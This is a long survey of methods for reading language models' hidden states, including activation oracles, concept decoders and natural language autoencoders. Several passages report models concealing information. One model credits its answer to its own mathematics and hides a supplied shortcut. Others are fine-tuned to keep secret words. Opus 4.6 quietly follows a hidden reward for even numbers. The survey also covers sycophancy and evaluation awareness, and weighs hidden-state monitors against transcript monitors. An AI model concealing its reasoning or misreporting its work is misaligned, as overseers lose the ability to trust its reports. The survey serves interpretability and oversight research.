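A reader that received a single middle layer was about as accurate as one that received every layer. However, edits found with the all-layer reader usually moved the target model's behaviour to the new value, while those found with the single-layer reader changed the readout but left the behaviour largely as it was. The search only had to find numbers that affected the reader, and the target model apparently did not rely on the ones found with the single-layer reader.

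The researchers made the other kind of edit without using the reader. They traced which units in the network influenced the country the model assumed, and chose 14 units for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea by hand. In one example, a user writes about needing kimchi stew every morning and asks for an information box. As the researchers strengthened the France units, the target model became more likely to fill in "France", and the reader's answer shifted with it. This time both readers followed the change, although neither had seen such edits in training. This is better evidence of faithfulness than accuracy alone, though it covers only three countries.

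### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

A reader's answer doesn't show which part of the hidden state produced it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by splitting the reader in two. An encoder turns each hidden state into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions from those lists alone. In symbols,

a′ = E · TopK(W a + b),

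where a is the hidden state, W and b give each concept a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and E turns the result back into a list the decoder can take in. With five concepts scored 0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 2.4 and −1.0 and k = 2, only the second and fourth get through. The real encoder chooses 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. It never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to the expected answer.

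The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, cut into stretches of 48 tokens. The target model read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its hidden states at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicted the last 16 tokens. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on Transluce's user data, leaving out gender and age. The decoder eventually did about as well on those two attributes as a reader that received the full hidden states.

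To make the concepts understandable, a separate automated process wrote a description of each one based on the passages that activated it most. The descriptions vary in quality. For a user the model took to be a man, the concepts listed as relevant were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

In one test, the user asked the target model for a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut", which gave the model a reason to hide the hint. When the model was asked afterwards if it had used a shortcut, its replies tended to attribute the answer to its own clever mathematics. The decoder revealed the hint much more often. It was most accurate when the researchers removed the list of concepts and gave it the full hidden states, but nobody could then trace its answers.

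Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose description mentions legal or formal contexts. This is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the description is broad, requests for bomb-making instructions are associated with the law anyway, and the question itself suggested self-interest.

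The evidence is stronger for an arithmetic mistake that the same model often makes, answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had found that suppressing units related to dates corrects the error, so the model was using that information. Nobody has done a comparable test for liability.

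### Activation oracles

The readers described so far answer questions similar to those they were trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a reader that could answer almost any question, so they trained one on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Source of the hidden states | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or instruction | a chat with a system prompt, from Pan and colleagues' data | "What is the assistant's tone?" | "Formal and professional" |
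| Classification | a film review, a factual claim or similar text | "Is this sentiment positive?" | yes or no |
| Surrounding text | 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens from a web page or chat | Which tokens came just before, or after? | those 1 to 20 tokens |

The surrounding-text task needs no human labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. With the total fixed at 400,000 training examples, a reader trained with 60% of them from this task did better on most tests than one trained without it.

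The researchers also changed how hidden states enter the reader. Instead of overwriting the state at a placeholder, they add to it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the reader's own state, v is the target model's state and ‖ ‖ means length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v twentyfold before adding it. States from any layer therefore arrive at a suitable size, and nobody has to search for a scale as with untrained patching.

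All training used hidden states from the original models, while the tests used copies that had been fine-tuned, often to conceal information. In the Taboo task, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about one word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The oracle received hidden states from a conversation and answered a single question. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another task, where a model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

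Methods that use only the model's text are still competitive. The best of these had the model complete a sentence in the user's turn that began with "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the text-only methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third.

In an audit of models trained to give bad advice, the oracle received the difference between hidden states before and after fine-tuning. Using hidden states from harmless conversations, it helped an auditing program identify the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments. An earlier method did equally well but needed about 100 trial runs to tune. Karvonen and colleagues also ran a version of Li and colleagues' tests, which use invented people to check whether a reader is only recovering the input text.

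In later experiments with secret words, oracles' accuracy ranged from 17% to more than 90%, depending on the model, prompt and layer. For one Qwen3.6-27B oracle, taking the hidden states from three-quarters of the way through the network instead of halfway raised accuracy from 6% to 41%.

### Vague answers and inventions

Oracles have done worse on ordinary models than on models trained to hide one word. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles for the Qwen3 models while those models worked through problems. Of the oracles' answers to 77 questions, 49.4% were vague. A typical one was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which applies to almost any maths problem.

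The oracle's more specific answers were often made up. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When asked which number the model was about to give for a sum, the oracle repeatedly answered "10" or "12", whether the result was 138 or −8,369.

Training on surrounding text causes another difficulty because it teaches the oracle to recover nearby words. In one test, pairs of solutions contained the same short phrase, but one solution was to a complete puzzle and the other to a puzzle with a missing fact. The preceding text differed, so the target model's hidden states did too, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs.

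In their most encouraging result, Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards speaking like a pirate, but so slightly that its reply about its day hardly changed. A language model that read only the reply did not detect the persona. The oracle described the steered model as eager to explore and "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". This is a single demonstration, and the researchers had added the persona themselves. Models fine-tuned to keep a secret may contain a similarly strong added signal, which could explain why oracles do so well on them.

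### Wording and confidence

Models trained to read hidden states are still as sensitive to a question's wording as patching without training, so researchers often try several questions. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings in one experiment and kept the best one for each method and case. An analyst looking for an unknown perspective can't tell which wording is best.

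Simple biases can be averaged out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to determine whether a model believes it is being tested ("evaluation") or in normal use ("deployment"). The oracle may favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. Suppose "evaluation" should lead by 0.4 points based on the hidden state, and coming last adds 1 point to an option's score. "Evaluation" then leads by 1.4 points when it comes last and trails by 0.6 when it comes first, which averages to the correct lead of 0.4.

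Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (answering to please the user), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Yet in 83% of pairs, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic answer than for the normal one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this bias toward "No" explains the poor sycophancy results of Jakkli and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also compared pairs and found only 55–60%, though the two teams used different tests.

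*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, using secret words. Asking the oracles to write down their confidence as a number gave no useful information, and for Qwen3.6-27B the number was higher on average when the answer was wrong.

Two other measures worked. One was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and count how often the most common answer came up. The other was to have the oracle score each of the 20 possible secret words, which gave the best accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. But scoring requires a list of candidates and always picks one of them, even if the hidden state contains none. Someone asking who is counting pills in a short story would have to guess the candidates first.

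Requiring repeated answers to agree can leave most questions unanswered. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions got one. Out of 1,000 questions, that leaves about 183 correct answers instead of 466. Checking for agreement also doesn't catch a habit such as answering "10" to every sum.

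### Better training data

Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the vagueness to the LatentQA questions, which often ask for details of a long prompt that the hidden states may not contain. To replace these questions, they had another model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle has to answer using hidden states from the first part, and the question should be hard to answer from that part's text alone.

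On the team's own tests, where 0 is chance level, this change raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Taking states from five neighbouring layers, training on text the target model had written, and strengthening the inserted states brought it to 0.435. The answers became less vague and contained fewer invented details, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability "marginal" and report that the oracles still hallucinate often. They also say that in many settings, reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

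Questions about the user have become a large part of the training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives hidden states from every layer. These questions make up 37.5% of its training examples, the same share as the surrounding-text task.

### Concepts an oracle stops naming

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without writing it, then trained oracles on the hidden states of those copies. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

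A probe could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had the information but did not turn it into an answer. One possible reason is that the secret was present in every training example, so it never helped distinguish one correct answer from another and the oracle did not learn to mention it. The drop was smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

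A study posted on the forum LessWrong reports a similar failure in oracles built from two models that already had odd habits, one involving Italian food and the other military submarines. The oracles rarely identified these habits. The usual remedy is to train the oracle from a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. But some behaviour emerges during pre-training, and if a persona forms that early, there may be no usable version of the model without it.

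## Does a description come from the hidden state or from the reader's own knowledge?

A reader can omit information that the hidden state contains, as when an oracle fails to name a secret word. It can also add information that the hidden state lacks, because the reader is a language model with its own knowledge of the world. Suppose a target model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and the reader answers that this person comes from Pakistan. The target may have represented the country, or the reader may have recovered only the name and inferred the country from it.

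Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) designed experiments to tell these cases apart. They call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. Aziz's name isn't privileged because it is in the input, but the country that the target associates with him could be.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with six kinds of fact that earlier papers had used to test readers, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. They tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA questions. In each test, the target and the reader were copies of the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. For comparison, they also gave that model the input and the question as ordinary text, without hidden states.

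| Average accuracy | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, the text-only model matched or beat the readers, which suggests that these questions did not require privileged information. The trained Llama reader did better on two of the six tasks, athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), but the scoring may have helped it. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalises wordy answers, and LatentQA had trained the reader to answer briefly.

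The patching scores were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same Llama jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still below the text-only score.

### Rebuilding the input

The reader did as well as a model that received the input text, even though the reader never received it. It may recover the text from the hidden states and then answer from that, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 hidden states. They used this model to rebuild the test inputs, then had a language model answer the questions from the rebuilt text.

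Text rebuilt from the hidden states of every token was almost perfect, scoring about 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. Answers based on it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reader's. Text rebuilt from a single hidden state preserved much less, with BLEU scores of 6 to 13 for Llama. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which kept the year and the mention of a sports ground but got the name wrong. Even so, answers based on such texts did about as well as patching on half the tasks, although patching had one attempt per target layer.

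This shows that text inversion could explain the readers' scores, but not that the readers actually use it. Activation oracles are trained to recover nearby words, though, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned the same two steps into a method. One model rebuilds the text from a hidden state without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can read the rebuilt text to see whether a mistake came from the rebuilding or the answering. On hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier reader. However, in 28% of its outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a failed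 reconstruction may reflect the limits of the rebuilding model, even if the state held the information. A further drawback for finding unvoiced perspectives is that the method learns to reproduce what the text contains, so its training does little to make it report a narrator's motive that the text leaves out.

### PersonaQA

To get questions that a model couldn't answer from the text, Li and colleagues then built PersonaQA, a test about 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a copy of the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. The reader got none of this training. The target then processed "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the reader had to supply that person's attributes from the target's hidden states.

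In the original version, the attributes fit the names. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the attributes, so a name is no longer a clue to the country. In the fantasy version, the people, places and games are all made up. The table shows how often each method gave the right country for Llama.

| Version | Example | Text only | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
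| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained reader's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.03 when the names were no longer a clue to the country, and to zero for the fantasy people. For Ministral, it fell from 1.00 to 0.01 and then to zero. Li and colleagues also compared the reader's answers about the shuffled Llama model with the original countries, and 94% matched. The target model had learned that Aziz was French, for example, but the reader mostly gave the country that each name suggested.

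The fantasy target had learned its facts too. When it completed sentences about the people, it gave the right country 86% of the time and the right music genre 92% of the time.

Patching did better on two shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But these scores use the any-layer rule, and a text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 0.19 on both, so most of the success was probably luck.

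In the reverse test, the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the fantasy people, and the reader was a copy that had. A reader that described only the target's hidden states would score zero, because those states contain no facts about these people. The trained reader named the right favourite food 45% of the time and averaged 0.27 over the six attributes. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing from the list could score about 0.10. The country score of 0.12 is close to that, but guessing is unlikely to explain the food score.

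In another experiment, the target learned the shuffled facts first, and then the reader learned them too. Before either model had learned them, 1–3% of the readouts contained the right attribute. The rate was 2–3% after the target learned them and rose to 19–35% once the reader had as well.

In the experiment closest to identifying an unnamed character, the target was given a list of someone's tastes, ending with "Their name is". A reader that had learned the original facts never produced the full name of a person from the shuffled set. It got part of the name right in up to 14% of cases when reading from the last layers, probably because the target was about to write the first name. A reader that had learned the same facts as the target gave the full name in 15–19% of cases.

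### Were the facts in the hidden states?

These experiments show that readers fill gaps with their own knowledge. The experiments are weaker evidence that readers can't report privileged information, because the hidden states may not have contained the facts. A model that has only read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not retrieve his favourite sport until a sentence requires it. Li and colleagues trained probes on such hidden states for a larger set of fantasy people, and the probes scored only 0.18 to 0.38.

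Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles and 100 people. In open models, untrained patching identified about 5% of the attributes, and fully trained oracles identified about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a guess would rarely have been right. The better oracles therefore seem to have read something the target had learned.

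The targets themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes-or-no questions. Low scores on PersonaQA may therefore reflect how firmly the targets learned the facts in fine-tuning as much as how well the readers work.

### A bitter retired officer

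The same problem affects descriptions of characters. Consider this passage:

"I still polish the boots on Sundays, though nobody inspects them now. Thirty-one years, and they gave me a clock."

Suppose a reader receives the hidden state at the last full stop and describes the narrator as "a bitter retired officer". The reader could have recovered only a few words from the passage and added the officer from a stereotype, as it supplied Pakistan from a name. The passage mentions neither the army nor bitterness, but boots and inspections suggest a soldier, and a clock after thirty-one years suggests a grievance. So although the description looks like an unvoiced perspective, the target may have represented an officer, a school caretaker or nobody in particular.

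The wording of the question can also distort the description. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the hidden states came from a sentence about a New Zealand coin. When the prompt said the currency must be the shekel, the trained reader's answer was the shekel. When the prompt tentatively suggested the forint, the answer was the New Zealand dollar, which was correct. A question like "Why is the narrator bitter?" could therefore produce an answer that describes bitterness even if the hidden states don't represent it.

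Four controls would help find the source of the description. Two of them need extra training data, such as stories in which this narrator is a cheerful theatre dresser who looks after the costume boots.

| Control | What to do | If the reader supplied the officer | If the target represented an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Give the reader the passage as text, without hidden states | "A retired officer" again | Possibly the same answer, if both models make the same inference |
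| Shuffled attributes | Train a copy of the target on the dresser stories | Still "a retired officer" | "A theatre dresser", once the target has learned the stories |
| Mismatched hidden states | Insert states from an unrelated passage | "A retired officer" again, if this is a fixed habit | A different description |
| Reader with different knowledge | Train a copy of the reader on the dresser stories | "A theatre dresser" | Still "a retired officer" |

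Testing the reader on mismatched states can rule out a description that it would give for any input. The reader could still recover words from the state and give a stereotype based on them, and this test would miss that because the words also change with the passage. Bauer and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they give the oracle hidden states from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. If its answers differ, it must be using more than the tokens themselves. For the narrator, this would mean taking the state at "clock" from two stories that have different beginnings but end with the same sentence.

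Varying the inserted state in other ways also helps. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an experiment that moves hidden states from one model to another. Putting the receiving model's own states back left its accuracy unchanged, so the insertion itself did no damage. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero, so accuracy depended on which vector was inserted.

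Fine-tuning two copies of one reader on different stories gives a cleaner comparison than using a reader from another model family, because the copies differ only in what they know. A reader from another family may also read the states poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, it scored only 0.00 to 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, so its failures would have been hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a small Qwen model, which rebuilt texts from Llama's states about as well as Llama did.

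### What equal scores leave open

The two scores of 0.64 do not mean that the trained reader ignored the hidden states, which were its only source of information about the input. The question was about "the official currency" and did not name the country, so a reader that ignored the states would have had to guess.

Equal averages can also hide different answers. If two methods are each right on 64% of questions and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on

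2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 46%

of the questions. Comparing the answers one by one would show whether the reader knows things that the text-only model doesn't.

A faithful reader may also be unable to beat the baseline. When the target and the text-only model are copies of the same model, both will infer Pakistan from the name Aziz, so a reader that correctly reports the target's inference scores the same as the text-only model. Similarly, if the target represents the narrator who counts pills as a nurse, and anyone who reads the passage would also think of a nurse, the description is correct and unvoiced but not privileged. Li and colleagues suggest testing on inputs to which the target and the reader respond differently. If the reader's answer changes when it receives the target's hidden states, the new answer probably reflects information in those states.

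A readout that recovers only the input can still show which parts of it the model has kept. The hidden state at the end of a long story might preserve information about the narrator's boots but not the clock. Later text that depends on that state alone then couldn't draw on the grievance. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about a baseline model trained on the same questions but given the preceding text instead of hidden states. In one early run it did about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular hidden state contains, but no better for monitoring a model than reading its text.

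### Beyond small models and factual questions

Li and colleagues list two limits of their study, which used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions. The second limit matters more for perspectives. PersonaQA's questions are about facts that the target model memorised during training, whereas a model usually infers an author or a character from the text it is given. A reader could fail to recover memorised facts and still describe an inferred author or character well.

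Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a text-only baseline in *Would this change your answer?* to study behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Another model had to predict from the conversation whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B did not improve when it could also consult an activation oracle or either of two other tools that read hidden states. The tools did affect its answers, but misleading readouts cancelled out the helpful ones.

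Similar tools do help with models that researchers have fine-tuned to keep a secret, because the secret appears nowhere in the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generalizes this with a formal framework in which a hidden-state monitor can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that is in the hidden states but not in the input, such as a fine-tuned secret.

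In practice, the result also depends on which model reads the transcript. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. With hidden states from the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 when it had only the final hidden state.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same dependence when a model infers facts about an author. They removed documents that gave the answer away, then had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. Qwen was given either the text or written descriptions of its own hidden states at several points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Claude Opus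 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either.

The descriptions add little compared with Opus, but compared with Qwen they seem to reveal an inference about the author that Qwen makes and can't put into words when asked. Qwen is the relevant baseline for finding out what Qwen represents, but even this result may come partly from the reader's own knowledge. The reader's training rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the hidden state, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a state without being right about what the state does. The reader also began its training on notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 about which features of a text best predict the next words, and it may have learned from them how to recognise a teenage blogger or an eighteenth-century book.

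## Can hidden states be put into words without asking a question?

The descriptions that helped Qwen guess an author's age group or native language came from a natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state without being asked a question. An activation oracle needs someone to ask the right question, and the wording of that question can suggest the answer. An unprompted description is therefore stronger evidence, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

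An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a narrower format, which here is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained such autoencoders for three Claude models. Chalnev (2026) independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

### From hidden state to text and back

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as using three copies of one model: a target that stays unchanged, a verbalizer that turns hidden states into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into hidden states.

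1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers save its hidden state h at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token, inside a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. It writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and nothing else. A fitted linear map turns its hidden state at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
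4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

The loss is the average squared distance,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

over many hidden states, all scaled to length 1, and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because it outputs whole words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes those with below-average reconstruction error more probable. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.30, so the first two become more probable.

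To report the quality of the reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / L₀,

where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average hidden state. Suppose L₀ is 0.80. A loss of 0.52 then gives an FVE of 0.35, and a loss of 0.24 gives 0.70. The real autoencoders started at about 0.3 to 0.4, after a preparatory stage called the warm start, and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

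These scores weight information by how much it changes the hidden state, which may not match how much it matters to people. If a perspective accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of every description lowers FVE by only about 0.01. A description could therefore score well and still omit the inspector who made "safe" less likely in the bridge example.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Each hidden state takes around 500 tokens to describe, so describing the hidden state at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. But related models can share a trained autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned copies of its original model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model tested.

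### What the warm start puts into the descriptions

The loss doesn't require readable English; any string of tokens would do if the reconstructor could turn it back into the right numbers. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The verbalizer also had never received a hidden state from deep in the network in place of a word, and at first it wrote nonsense.

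For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 without the hidden states. They prompted Opus to write notes on the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". The verbalizer was then trained to write these notes from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the notes. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to what it had learned at this stage.

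Finished descriptions still follow the style of the notes, with short paragraphs under topic headings and usually a final paragraph about the last token, as the prompt for the notes required. For a text about a political purge in Korea in 1519 that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Opus noted the style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". A verbalizer that starts from such notes learns to describe genre, tone and what comes next, but gets less practice describing what a narrator wants or conceals.

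About 95% of the training text for the Claude autoencoders resembled pre-training data, and only a small part came from chats, partly because raw text has no assistant persona for Opus to speculate about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the notes introduce unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this by changing the notes. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, and in one version every note ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but reconstruction training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the notes, through devices such as metaphors about merchant networks. After 200 steps,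 only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage used up space without helping to distinguish one hidden state from another. A bias that varies with the text is harder to remove. If the notes portrayed every gloomy narrator as a retired officer, "retired officer" would help the reconstructor recognise gloomy passages, so training could reward the phrase.

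### A user the model took for a Russian speaker

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* summarises the main example, in which the model replied in Russian to a despondent user who had written in English at 3 a.m. The user had a glass of vodka, and their mother was asleep in the next room.

The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, starting even before the word "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

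Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

Because the references came so early and had so little basis in the text, the team suspected a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the replies untranslated. They searched for such examples and found them.

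The faulty data also explains why a model would form this picture of its users. If an English prompt is an unlabeled translation from Russian and the reply is in Russian, the best way to predict the reply is to infer the author's native language from small cues. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, inferring the type of author likewise helped predict the rest of the article.

The discovery supports the general hypothesis more than the exact wording of the descriptions. Counting the word "Russian" can't distinguish a belief about the user from preparation for a Russian reply, since both would appear before the switch. The idea may also have come from the verbalizer. Anthropic's autoencoders usually start from an early version of the model under study, so this verbalizer may have learned to associate such messages with Russian from the same faulty examples. Starting a second verbalizer from a version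 that never saw those examples would help show whether the idea came from the model's hidden states or from the verbalizer.

### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by changing its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the carrot couplet, using Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gives a direction,

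Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

where R is the reconstructor. Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out. The researchers then added this direction to the real hidden state at the line break:

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the hidden state. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

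Replacing the whole hidden state with one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the team had an autoencoder for the layer at which earlier work had located the planning. So a description may be right about a plan even at a layer that isn't the best place to change it.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may have produced the mice just by making that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

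At the last character of the formula, the description of the hidden state mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions and added it at that position only. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after they added a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. The edit named no answer the model could copy, so the direction must have affected something that comes before the choice of a number.

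Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the added direction may only deliver the content of the edit, as if someone had written in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the experiment shows that this state can affect the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

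### Which claims tend to be true?

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain false claims about the text the target model has just read. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

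Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in such errors by having a language model split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. In the figures Zhang and Turner cite, 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

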